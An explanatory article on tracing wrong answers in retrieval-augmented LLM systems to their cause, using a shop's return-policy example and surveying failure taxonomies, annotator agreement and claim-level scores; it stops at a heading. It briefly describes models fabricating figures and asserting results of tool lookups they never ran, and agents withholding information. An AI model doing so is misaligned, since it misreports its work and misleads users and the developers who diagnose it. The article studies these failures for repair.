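# Finding the cause of a wrong answer in LLM systems: fabrication, retrieval, outdated information, prompt wording and missing steps

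## Five causes of the same wrong answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to customers usually combine it with written instructions, a search engine over their documents and connections to their databases. Any part of this system may cause a wrong answer. Fault attribution means identifying the part of the system, or the step in a run, that caused the wrong output. Developers need it because different causes require very different repairs. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a team that retrains its model to fix errors caused by outdated data, when connecting the model to current documents would work better.

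### The path of a question

The system adds the customer's question to a prompt, the text in which the developer has told the model what its job is and how to do it. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever then fetches passages from a collection of documents, and the language model, here called the generator, answers from them.

Before any question arrives, the software prepares for the search by cutting the documents into chunks, passages short enough to handle one at a time. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software stores the results in an index. When a question comes in, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the retriever returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. A reranker, a separate model, then compares the question with each of these chunks,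 reorders them and passes on only the best. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline of this kind to study its errors. Some pipelines also have a rewriter, which rephrases the question before the search. Much of the retrieved text never reaches the generator. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, set their test pipelines to give the reranker up to 64 chunks and the generator six, where the designs allowed it.

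A model's context is everything it receives for one answer, including instructions, retrieved passages and earlier turns of the conversation. A tool call is a structured request, such as a database query, that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. The software then adds the result to the context. The trace is the ordered record of prompts, retrieved passages, tool calls, tool results and model outputs.

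### One answer with five histories

A customer asks the assistant on a shop's website how long they have to return a laptop. The right answer is 14 days, because the shop cut the return period from 30 days on 1 March 2026. The assistant replies, "Under our policy, you can return your laptop within 30 days." This wrong answer could have at least five different causes.

- (a) The retriever supplied the current laptop page, which gives 14 days, and the model wrote 30, a figure found nowhere on the page. This is fabrication: stated content that neither the supplied material nor anything the model reliably knows supports.
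- (b) The retriever fetched the page on phones, which customers may still return for 30 days. This is a retrieval failure: the needed text exists in the collection but does not reach the model.
- (c) The retriever fetched the old laptop page, which applied until the end of February. This is staleness: information that was once right and no longer applies. It can sit in the documents, in the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that hold whatever the model has learned) or in the answer key that developers grade against.
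- (d) The prompt told the model to quote the shop's general terms of sale. They say 30 days, which is correct for most goods, and the model quoted them. This is a literal compliance failure: the output satisfies the prompt as written but not what its author wanted.
- (e) The prompt required a lookup in the policy database. The lookup never ran, and the model gave a figure as though it had. This is a missing execution step: an action that the task required never took place, although the output implies that it did.

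The customer and anyone who grades the answer see the same words whatever the cause. A grader who knows the policy can tell that the reply is wrong, but not what caused the error. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about a score of zero on exact match, a measure that compares an answer with the expected one. The retriever may have missed the right document, the software may have left the relevant passage out of the final context, or the generator may have had the passage and still answered wrongly. An engineer would respond differently in each case. Checking the reply against the facts does not help much either. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives a central bank's interest rate as 4.25 percent when the latest figure is 5 percent, and the mismatch fits outdated knowledge and failed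 retrieval equally well.

The wording of a wrong answer can mislead a developer about its cause. In an illustrative example from Naveed and colleagues, an employee chatbot is asked about parental leave and replies that the documents do not contain the information. The developer suspects the search, but the log shows that the generator received the passage with the number of days and did not use it. The same researchers also examined 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG pipelines. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71 percent had a fault in at least one stage before the generator. Blaming the generator just because it wrote the answer is therefore a poor default, although the figure does not prove that the earlier faults caused the wrong answers, since a pipeline can contain a fault that makes no difference.

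The trace separates most of the five histories, but it looks the same for two possible causes of (a). If the model recalled 30 from the shop's old policy in its training data, the cause is outdated information in the weights. If it produced 30 only because that is a typical number for a return period, the cause is fabrication.

The causes also overlap. History (c) is a retrieval failure as well as a case of outdated information if the new laptop page was in the collection but the retriever didn't return it. In (b), the retriever returned the wrong page, and the generator then applied a rule about phones to a laptop. Leung and colleagues, who published one of several lists of error types, warn that these types often occur together because early errors cause later ones.

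### Two conventions for naming the cause

When more than one thing went wrong, someone has to decide which to call the cause. Researchers use two conventions for this, and they do not always say which one they are following.

One approach is to name the earliest faulty stage. When Leung and colleagues labelled several hundred wrong answers by hand, the annotators chose the first pipeline stage that showed an error, because errors propagate. By this rule, the retriever caused (b), whatever the generator then did with the page on phones.

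The other is to look for the smallest change that would have made the answer right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formalized this idea for teams of LLM agents, which are models that work through a task by taking one action after another. In their definition, Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. The run τ′ is the same as τ up to time t, when agent i's action is replaced with a correct one, and the later steps follow from that correction. The original action is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, meaning that correcting this one action turns failure into success. If several mistakes in a run pass this test, Zhang and colleagues take the earliest. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and tie-break. A long run may contain many harmless mistakes, and *DCFA* (2026), which proposes a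 method for finding decisive errors, argues that they are the most useful place to make a repair.

The conventions agree on (b), because supplying the right page would have given the customer the right answer. History (e) is harder because it contains two faults. A required lookup is missing, and the reply gives a fabricated figure that nothing in the context supports. Liu and colleagues have a category for missing tool calls, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts it as fabrication when an agent asserts the result of a lookup it never performed.

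Under the convention that the cause is the fault whose correction would have made the answer right, the cause in (e) is the missing step, because running the lookup would have produced "14 days". If the model had only refrained from inventing a figure, it would have told the customer that it could not check the policy, which is honest and much better than a false answer but is still not "14 days". An annotator who looks for the earliest faulty stage in the trace would instead write down "fabrication", because a call that never ran leaves no entry and the first entry that shows an error is the generator's reply.

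An annotator could count the missing lookup as faulty behaviour that comes before the reply, in which case the two conventions agree again. The verdict therefore depends on whether the list of stages allows for steps that did not happen, and a list drawn up for a search pipeline may well not. *DeFA* (2026), another attribution method, asks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the step in question. This test rules out changing "30" to "14" in the reply, which might otherwise count as the smallest change, because the model had not been given the 14-day figure when it wrote the reply.

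The opposite disagreement can also occur. Suppose nobody had updated the policy database and it still held 30. The skipped lookup would still be the earliest fault, but running it would not have corrected the answer. Updating the database alone would not have corrected it either, because the model never consulted the database. A test that changes one thing at a time therefore finds no cause, even though the skipped lookup and the outdated database are both clearly faults.

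There is only a rough estimate of how often the conventions pick different steps in practice. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to failure in 88 failed runs from the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, and compared it with the decisive step that human experts had marked. The two coincided in 40 runs. In 37 the deviation came earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the agents only acted on it at the decisive step. In the remaining 11 it came later, and in most of these the experts had marked a real mistake that the agents later repaired. If that reading is right, those labels don't meet the definition of a decisive step, because correcting a mistake that the agents repaired anyway could not have rescued the run. Wang and colleagues used an LLM to annotate the runs, with no measure of agreement between human annotators,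 so some of the differences may come from the annotator and not from the conventions.

Naming the earliest fault is risky because something near the start of a run nearly always looks deficient. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults themselves, so they didn't need a convention for choosing which fault to name. They used questions that take three rounds of searching, corrupted one known round, let the run continue, and then tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify that round. One method, based on coverage, was right in 91 percent of failed runs when the fault lay in the first round and in none when it lay in the second or third. It named the first round in 96 percent of all failures. The samples were small (43, 36 and 21 failed runs), but the pattern is clear.

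If software reports only one cause for each wrong answer, the order of its checks determines which cause it reports when several apply, whether or not its developers intended this. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing RAG systems, checks retrieval before generation and attributes an error to the generator only if the earlier checks find no fault. Such a tool would always attribute (b) to retrieval, so its counts would never include the model's misuse of the phone page.

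### Error detection, fault attribution and source attribution

For anyone who has the right answer, detecting an error is much easier than finding its cause. Annotators reviewed the agent runs in *AgentHallu* with the correct solutions available. On their first pass, they agreed on whether the outcome was wrong in 98.9 percent of cases and on which step was responsible in 77.9 percent.

Detection can also miss faults. Of the 1,500 runs that Naveed and colleagues studied, 37 percent contained at least one faulty stage, and more than a third of those still ended in a correct answer. In their example, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the generator answers correctly from its training, so the fault stays hidden until someone asks about a company procedure that isn't in any model's training data. A fault in the shop's assistant could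 have stayed hidden for months in the same way. Because 30 days was the right answer until the end of February, an assistant that fetched the phone page or skipped its lookup would have passed every test until then.

Source attribution is a separate task that identifies the text or stored knowledge an output came from, whether or not the output is right. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) ask whether a model drew on its context or its weights, and so whether it relied on the source the user intended. They argue that Air Canada, which was liable for its chatbot's misinformation about bereavement fares, could have checked the claim against its official policy if it had known where the answer came from.

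Knowing the source of a wrong answer helps, but it is not enough to identify the fault. For history (c), perfect source attribution returns the old laptop page, but the retriever may have ranked that page above the new one, or the shop may never have loaded the new one. For (d), it returns the general terms of sale, but the fault is in the prompt, which told the model to use them.

### How "hallucination" came to cover most of the five

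Many reports of wrong answers skip these distinctions and say that the model hallucinated. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the word to computer vision in 2000, where it was used positively for software that added plausible detail to sharpen a blurred picture. Researchers in machine translation then used it for fluent output unrelated to the source sentence, and those working on summaries used it for statements that the source document did not support, even true ones. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the standard definition of that period, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the meaning later widened to any fluent statement that is false about the world, and then to the inappropriate actions of agents.

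The term "hallucination" now covers most of what can go wrong. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists outdated knowledge and ambiguous prompts among its causes, and ignored instructions among its forms. The categories in *AgentHallu* include retrieving incorrect context and leaving out a required tool call. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to "tool bypass", in which a model simulates a tool's output instead of calling the tool, much as in (e). Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions and found no consistent meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would keep the word for errors stated with confidence, but in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* they found that only 35 percent of the papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error.

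How many of the shop's five histories count as hallucinations depends on the definition. If a hallucination is a departure from the supplied text, (c) and (d) don't count, because the model faithfully repeated the text it was given. All five count if the term covers any false statement, but then the developer learns from it only that the answer was wrong. The term may also lead the developer to look for the wrong cause, since fabricated content was relatively rare among the errors in the RAG system that Leung and colleagues examined.

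## Labelling failures by hand

People usually develop more precise labels than "hallucination" by reading failed runs and writing down what went wrong in each. They then group similar faults, define each group and count its failures. The resulting list of error types, or taxonomy, limits what later annotators can find because they can only choose labels that are on it.

### Seven failure points

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) published an early list of RAG failures in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They drew on three systems they had built. One helps doctoral students review research papers, one answers students' questions from course material, and one, built as a test, answered 1,000 biomedical questions from scientific papers. An automatic evaluator graded the biomedical answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had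 flagged as inaccurate and a sample of the rest. They judged the evaluator to be harsher than a human reader, though they were not biomedical experts.

Their seven points roughly follow the path of a question through the system:

1. Missing content: the documents do not contain the answer, and the system may answer anyway.
2. Missed top-ranked documents: the document with the answer ranks too low for the retriever to return it.
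3. Not in context: the retriever returns the document, but the software drops it before the model sees it.
4. Not extracted: the answer is in the context, but the model fails to pick it out, typically because of irrelevant or contradictory text.
5. Wrong format: the model ignores an instruction to answer with, say, a table.
6. Incorrect specificity: the answer is too general or too specific for what the user needs.
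7. Incomplete: the answer omits information that was in the context.

Barnett and colleagues gave no frequencies, so a developer can learn from the list what to look for but not where to look first.

### Sixteen error types and their counts

Leung and colleagues wanted a list that covered every stage of a realistic pipeline, including the chunking and reranking that simpler test systems leave out. They ran their pipeline on DragonBall, a set of questions about documents from finance, law and medicine, and sorted the errors into 16 types. The last column of the table shows how many of the 832 wrong answers in English had each type as their main error.

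| Stage | Error type | What happens | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to make sense alone | 0 |
| Chunking | Underchunking | Chunks are too large and mix several topics | 32 |
| Chunking | Context mismatch | A break between chunks separates a statement from the text that it depends on | 207 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The retriever does not return the relevant chunks | 229 |
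| Retrieval | Low relevance | The returned chunks relate only loosely to the question | 33 |
| Retrieval | Semantic drift | The returned chunks match the keywords but not the intent | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a necessary chunk | 53 |
| Reranking | Low precision | The reranker passes on irrelevant chunks | 6 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | 6 |
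| Generation | Fabricated content | The question is answerable, but the model adds unverifiable information | 34 |
| Generation | Parametric overreliance | The model relies on its training instead of the chunks | 4 |
| Generation | Incomplete answer | The answer is correct but lacks important details | 17 |
| Generation | Misinterpretation | The model misreads or misuses the chunks | 178 |
| Generation | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but does not address the question | 14 |
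| Generation | Chronological inconsistency | The model confuses dates or the order of events | 3 |
| Generation | Numerical error | The model miscalculates or misquotes a figure | 16 |

One of their examples shows why chunking should be its own stage. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave only general reasons such as climate and topography. The right answer was that the country faces the Pacific, where 60 percent of the world's typhoons form. The chunk containing this answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score. A developer who looked only at the search results would think the retriever was at fault. Leung and colleagues classify the error as context mismatch, because the chunker had separated the name from the fact.

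A second example is fabrication. The system had to summarize a patient's past medical history, and the generator described Parkinson's disease with tremors and slow movement. The context contained no such history, and the correct answer was that the patient had been generally healthy.

In a third case, the system was asked which stock exchange a company trades on, but the documents do not contain that information. The reranker passed irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York to the generator, which answered "The New York Stock Exchange". No document supports that answer either, yet Leung and colleagues classify it as low precision, a reranking error.

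An automatic classifier produced the counts in the table, and it picked the same stage as the human annotators in only 57.8 percent of the cases that both had labelled. The researchers themselves read 406 of the 832 answers that an LLM had marked as wrong, because the work requires a good knowledge of RAG systems, and they confirmed 377 as errors. If the rest contain the same share of false alarms, about 60 of the 832 were not errors.

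The annotators attributed 161 of the 377 hand-labelled errors (43 percent) to retrieval, 93 to generation, 77 to chunking and 46 to reranking. The classifier attributed only 127 of the same errors to retrieval and 122 to generation. It also chose "context mismatch" more often than the annotators did, so the figure of 207 is probably too high.

Fabricated content was the main failure type in 34 of the 832 answers, or 4 percent. Leung and colleagues contrast this with the attention that hallucination gets from researchers and the public. But the number is low partly because of how they assign labels. The annotators and the classifier both choose one stage first and then a type within that stage. If the retriever misses a chunk and the generator invents something to fill the gap, the label is "missed retrieval", and the invention does not appear in the count. The 34 are therefore mostly cases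 in which the generator made something up although it had the text it needed. The count helps someone decide what to repair, but it understates how often users read invented statements.

### Failures of a system that decides when to search again

Some RAG systems search several times for one answer, which gives them more ways to fail. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes one in which an LLM splits a question into parts, searches for each and checks whether the evidence covers everything the question requires. If something is missing, the system writes new queries and searches again, for up to three rounds by default.

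The sample contained 200 wrong answers, drawn equally from four sets of questions. An LLM sorted them by cause, and human experts checked its work. Retrieval accounted for 32.5 percent and generation for 31.0 percent. The remaining 36.5 percent came from the system's control logic, mostly from the step that checks the evidence (24.5 percent of all errors). This step sometimes drew a wrong conclusion from the documents or ended the search too early. Splitting the question badly caused another 9.0 percent, and rewriting the queries and filtering the evidence caused 1.5 percent each.

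The label "retrieval failure" is misleading here. According to Aghajani Asl and colleagues, the main root cause in this group was that the collection, a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, did not contain the information. Barnett and colleagues would call this missing content. A developer who saw 32.5 percent under "retrieval" might install a better retriever, but that would not help with questions whose answers are missing from the collection.

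### Fourteen failure modes in teams of agents

Researchers who study teams of agents often start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators studied seven frameworks for building such teams on more than 200 tasks. They developed the categories in repeated rounds, testing each time how well they agreed, and ended with 14 failure modes in three groups:

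- Specification issues: an agent disobeys the task specification, disobeys its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history or does not know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: an agent restarts the conversation, fails to ask for clarification, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores another agent's input or acts against its own reasoning.
- Task verification: the team stops too early, checks its work incompletely or not at all, or checks it incorrectly.

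These modes describe how the agents behaved but do not identify where a wrong statement came from. An annotator could apply the label "incorrect verification" whether the figure that reached the user was invented or outdated.

The categories also depend on which systems the annotators examined. MAST came from teams whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose agents each keep a private context. Three MAST modes do not arise in these teams: repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations. These teams also have failures that MAST does not include, such as when one agent never discovers that another has a capability it needs.

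Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, found a larger gap when they studied agents of all kinds, not only teams. They collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and sorted them into 65 types. In a random sample of 50 failures, they judged that 39 did not fit any MAST mode. A rougher, type-by-type comparison of the same sample had suggested 33, and the two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain. MAST does draw finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

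Li and colleagues also label whether the agent, conditions outside it, or both together were responsible for a failure. When a tool call fails, for example, the agent may have invented an argument, or it may have sent a valid request to a service that was down. The service may also have returned malformed data that the agent did not check. All three look like a "tool failure", but the first calls for a change to the agent and the second does not. Of the 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, the researchers attributed 61 percent to outside conditions and 39 percent to the agent.

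### How well annotators agree

Annotators can agree by chance, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

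Cemri and colleagues reported a very high κ of 0.88 for MAST, but their annotators had refined the definitions together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) used three other annotators, who had practised on examples with known labels, and four categories derived from MAST. Their κ for the main category was 0.62, using a version of the measure for more than two people. They also marked the earliest point in each run at which someone could have acted on the fault. All three chose the same point in 73.88 percent of runs, and at least two did in 95.90 percent. A fourth annotator then settled the final labels and could overrule the others.

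Li and colleagues started much lower, with a κ of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot round, and then rewrote their definitions and the rules for borderline cases. A second annotator, who could not see the existing labels, then labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from research papers. On the GitHub failures, κ was 0.71 for who was responsible and 0.65 for the type of failure. Across both sets and all the labels, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. Most of the improvement probably came from the clearer rules, which suggests that a team using a taxonomy without its rulebook would get lower agreement than the published figure. Leung and colleagues gave no such figure for their human annotators, so it is unclear how much of the classifier's disagreement with them was on cases where two people would also have disagreed.

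High agreement does not make the labels correct. Annotators who all follow the rule "name the earliest faulty stage" can agree perfectly on a fault that made no difference to the answer.

### Where the five causes fit

The next table applies the definitions from four of these schemes to the shop assistant's answer of 30 days instead of 14. "At best" marks a category that fits only loosely.

| Cause | Barnett and colleagues | Leung and colleagues | Aghajani Asl and colleagues | MAST |
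|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fabrication | Not extracted | Fabricated content | Generation failure | No category |
| (b) Retrieval failure | Missed top-ranked documents | Missed retrieval | Retrieval failure | No category |
| (c) Staleness, only the old page exists | Missing content | Excluded | Retrieval failure | No category |
| (c) Staleness, the new page also exists | Missed top-ranked documents | Missed retrieval | Retrieval failure | No category |
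| (d) Literal compliance failure | Incorrect specificity, at best | Contextual misalignment, at best | Generation failure, at best | Failing to ask for clarification, at best |
| (e) Missing execution step | No category | No category | Ending the search too early, at best | Disobeying the task specification |

None of the four has a separate category for outdated information. Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the document collection, so their counts cannot include answers that were wrong because the only available page was out of date. The absence of such errors from their results is therefore not evidence that they are rare. "Chronological inconsistency" mostly covers other errors. In their example, the model treats December 2021 as earlier than October 2021. An annotator might stretch the label to cover a case in which the model received both laptop pages and followed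 the old one.

A prompt that asks for the wrong thing is even harder to classify. An annotator who reads the assistant's reply in (d) with the 14-day page at hand might choose "contextual misalignment", since the general terms of sale are real and the quotation is accurate. That would put the fault in the generation stage, although the generator followed the prompt. The first group in MAST is called "specification issues", but its nearest modes concern agents that fail to follow their instructions, and here the model followed them. Barnett and colleagues come closest with "incorrect specificity", which includes cases where the designers wanted something particular, such as teaching material for students, and the system gave only the bare answer. This gap exists because annotators usually judge an output against the instructions or a reference answer. If they take the instructions as given,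 they will not look for a fault in them.

Leung and colleagues' list has no category for the missing lookup in (e) because their pipeline runs every stage for every question. Agents choose their own steps, so taxonomies of agent failures are more likely to have a label for a skipped step.

General surveys of hallucination have the opposite problem, because their broad sense of the word covers (a), (c) and (e) alike.

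### Why the counts do not carry over

Leung and colleagues ran their classifier on two more sets of questions, and the distribution of errors changed each time. For CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it attributed 76 percent of the errors to generation, compared with 33 percent for DragonBall in English. It found no chunking errors, because people had already cut the articles into self-contained passages. For the Chinese part of DragonBall, reranking accounted for 31 percent of the errors, up from 7 percent in English, although the researchers used the same retriever and reranker and changed only how they cut the documents and the language of the generator's prompt. Their generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably misread fewer passages, which would lower the share of generation errors.

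The kinds of failure researchers find also depend on where they look. In Li and colleagues' collection, failures of external tools and services made up 26.3 percent of the reports from GitHub but 2.8 percent of those from research papers. Planning failures made up 0.7 percent of the GitHub reports and 8.1 percent of those from papers. Developers file a bug report when a service breaks, but a bad plan may produce no error message. Li and colleagues warn against reading either set of figures as a failure rate for agents in general, because they cannot tell whether a failure went unreported or never happened.

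Even within one system, a label records what a reader believes caused the failure. Li and colleagues compared some of their labels with the repairs developers later made. In a sample of 50 failures, 17 had a visible fix. Developers fixed all ten failures attributed to outside conditions by changing something outside the agent. Of the seven attributed to the agent, they fixed four in the agent and three through changes to configuration, the framework or documentation. The labels mostly matched the fixes, but the records the annotators read sometimes included the fix, so the labels were not independent predictions.

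An annotator who finds the phone page in the shop assistant's trace will reasonably write "missed retrieval". But the trace doesn't show whether the model would have answered "14 days" if it had been given the laptop page. To find out, someone has to supply that page and ask the question again.

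## Scoring retrieval and generation separately

Running the system again takes time and money, and the log often already contains useful evidence. If the log includes the passages that reached the generator, and someone has written down the right answer, a developer can compare both with the system's answer to estimate whether retrieval or generation failed.

### Recall, precision and faithfulness

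A common way to do this is to compare the texts claim by claim. In the method that Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) published in *RAGChecker*, an LLM splits the reference answer and the system's answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false. It then decides for each claim whether another text supports it. Let G be the set of claims in the reference answer, M the set of claims in the model's answer, and P the k passages that the model received. Three scores follow:

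- Context recall = (number of claims in G that P supports) / (number of claims in G)
- Context precision = (number of passages in P that support at least one claim in G) / k
- Faithfulness = (number of claims in M that P supports) / (number of claims in M)

Context recall and context precision describe the retriever's work and ignore the model's answer. Faithfulness describes the generator's work and ignores the reference answer.

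Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about the conditions for returning a laptop. The reference answer contains four claims: the customer has 14 days to return it, the period starts on delivery, the charger must be in the box, and the shop pays the postage. The retriever supplies three passages. The laptop page gives the 14-day limit and when it starts, the postage page says the shop pays, and the refunds page says refunds arrive within five working days. The assistant replies, "You have 30 days from delivery. We pay the postage, and your refund will arrive within five working days."

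| Score | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context recall | The passages support 3 of the 4 reference claims (the charger is missing) | 0.75 |
| Context precision | 2 of the 3 passages support a reference claim (the refunds page does not) | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | The passages support 3 of the assistant's 4 claims (nothing supports 30 days) | 0.75 |

The 30-day figure is the most harmful mistake in this reply, but it lowers faithfulness no more than a trivial mistake would. An answer with ten claims, only one of them an invented figure, would still have a faithfulness of 0.9. Scoring the wrong claim by itself is therefore safer. The passages contained the 14-day figure and did not support 30 days, so the generator introduced this error.

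The claim about refunds is true and a passage supports it, but Ru and colleagues' method would count it as incorrect because the reference answer doesn't mention it. They divide incorrect claims into three groups: those supported by a passage that also contains part of the right answer, those supported only by an irrelevant passage, and those no passage supports. They count only the last group as hallucination.

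They scored eight RAG systems, combining two retrievers with four generators, on 4,162 questions from ten domains. In each system, roughly 78 to 92 percent of the claims that didn't match the reference answer had support in a retrieved passage. Some of these claims were probably true extras like the one about refunds, but the figures still show that an answer can score high on faithfulness and be wrong.

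The retriever and generator also affect each other's scores. When Ru and colleagues replaced a keyword search with a stronger retriever, context recall rose from 74.0 to 83.5 percent. The share of unsupported claims made by GPT-4, one of the generators, fell from 8.7 to 5.7 percent, although the model had not changed. GPT-4 also made slightly more incorrect claims that came from relevant passages. When faithfulness changes over time, a developer should check whether the retriever has changed before looking for a fault in the generator.

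An LLM does both the splitting and the checking, so its mistakes affect the scores. Ru and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements on 280 pairs of answers to see whether the overall scores rank answers as people do. The correlation for overall quality was 0.62, while the correlation between two human annotators was 0.70. This comparison did not test whether context recall and faithfulness identify the faulty part of a system.

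### A rule for choosing between the two

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn two of these scores into a diagnosis. Their example is an insurance officer whose assistant says that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater, when a clause excludes it. Either the clause never reached the model, or it did and the model contradicted it. Their rule for any wrong answer is:

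1. If context recall is low, it is a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness.
2. If context recall is adequate and faithfulness is low, it is a generation failure.
3. If both are adequate, the reference answer or the LLM judge that produced the scores is suspect, and a person should look.

They tested the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. It attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, and left 34 undetermined. It identified the planted cause in 91 percent of the 600, so only about 20 of its 566 attributions were wrong.

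Real errors are harder to diagnose. In the simulation, every answer had exactly one fault, in either retrieval or generation, and none came from an outdated document or a badly worded prompt. Whoever builds such a simulation also decides how strongly each fault affects the scores. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that in a live system, the scores are estimates from a judge model and inherit its errors. The result shows that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often they hold in real systems.

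### A similar test on real errors

The classifier behind Leung and colleagues' counts of error types works on the same principle, and they compared it with human labels on real errors. It needs to know which chunks contain the right answer. For their main dataset, they showed an LLM the question, the reference answer and every chunk of the source document, and asked it ten times which chunks were necessary. They kept those it chose more than eight times. The classifier then goes through the stages backwards:

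1. If more than half of the necessary chunks reached the generator, the error belongs to generation. It also belongs there if the LLM found no necessary chunks, because the question is then probably unanswerable and the model should have declined.
2. Otherwise, if the retriever returned a necessary chunk and the reranker dropped it, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, an LLM lists the concepts in the question and checks which of them appear in the necessary chunks. If fewer than 80 percent do, the error belongs to chunking, because the cuts have probably separated the answer from the words needed to find it.
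4. Any remaining error belongs to retrieval.

The next table compares its verdicts with those of the human annotators on the 377 confirmed errors. The numbers in bold are agreements.

| Annotators' verdict | Classifier: chunking | Classifier: retrieval | Classifier: reranking | Classifier: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | **49** | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | **85** | 12 | 40 | 161 |
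| Reranking | 6 | 8 | **22** | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | **62** | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The classifier and the annotators agreed on 218 errors, or 57.8 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.41. The largest group of disagreements consists of 40 errors that the annotators attributed to retrieval and the classifier attributed to generation. Of the 122 errors that the classifier attributed to generation, the annotators agreed on only 62. If the annotators were right, a developer who relied on the classifier for those errors would have worked on the wrong component about half the time.

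Part of the gap between 57.8 and 91 percent comes from having four stages to choose from instead of two. But merging chunking, retrieval and reranking into a single "before the generator" category only raises agreement to 76 percent, and attributing every error to that category would already give 75 percent agreement with the annotators. Unlike that baseline, the classifier identifies some generation errors, but it also wrongly attributes some earlier errors to the generator.

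The threshold in the first step probably explains some of the disagreements. Suppose a question compares two companies and needs two chunks about the first and one about the second. If only the first two reach the generator, more than half have arrived, so the classifier labels the error as a generation error, although the generator received nothing about the second company. Different conventions may explain other disagreements. The annotators named the earliest stage that showed an error, while the classifier starts at the last stage and stops as soon as the generator seems to have had enough information.

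For the exact error type, agreement fell to 40.3 percent. The classifier prompted an LLM ten times for the type of each error and used the most frequent reply. In 65 percent of the 832 cases, at least nine of the ten replies were the same, so consistent replies are not necessarily correct.

The alternatives did worse. When Leung and colleagues gave an LLM all the evidence in one prompt and asked for the error type, it matched the annotators' stage in 41.1 percent of cases. When they asked it about each stage in turn, starting with chunking, it matched in 47.5 percent and identified no chunking errors correctly. They chose the final design because it agreed best with these same labels, so its agreement on new data may be slightly lower than 57.8 percent. However, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did most of the judging, and a current model would probably do better.

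A judge that diagnoses errors without the retrieved text is even less reliable, because comparing answers cannot show what the retriever returned. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested RAG systems on 1,039 questions from Korean citizens that government experts had answered. They had GPT-4o compare each system's answer with the expert's and choose a reason for any error. For systems that also used GPT-4o as the generator, the judge attributed about 72 percent of errors to misinterpreting the law and about 27 percent to retrieval. Yet for 52 to 56 percent of the questions, the top 200 search results included none of the provisions the expert had cited. Unless the errors occurred mainly on questions where the search had succeeded, the generator often had no relevant provision to misinterpret.

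The same study also shows why recall should cover only the text that the generator received. The generator saw only the top 20 results, but recall was measured over the top 200. That recall did not predict correct answers, and in the four of 36 statistical tests where it had a significant effect, the effect was negative. Kim and Lee conclude that too much retrieved text harms the answer, but most of the results they counted never reached the generator.

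### Why low recall does not prove a retriever fault

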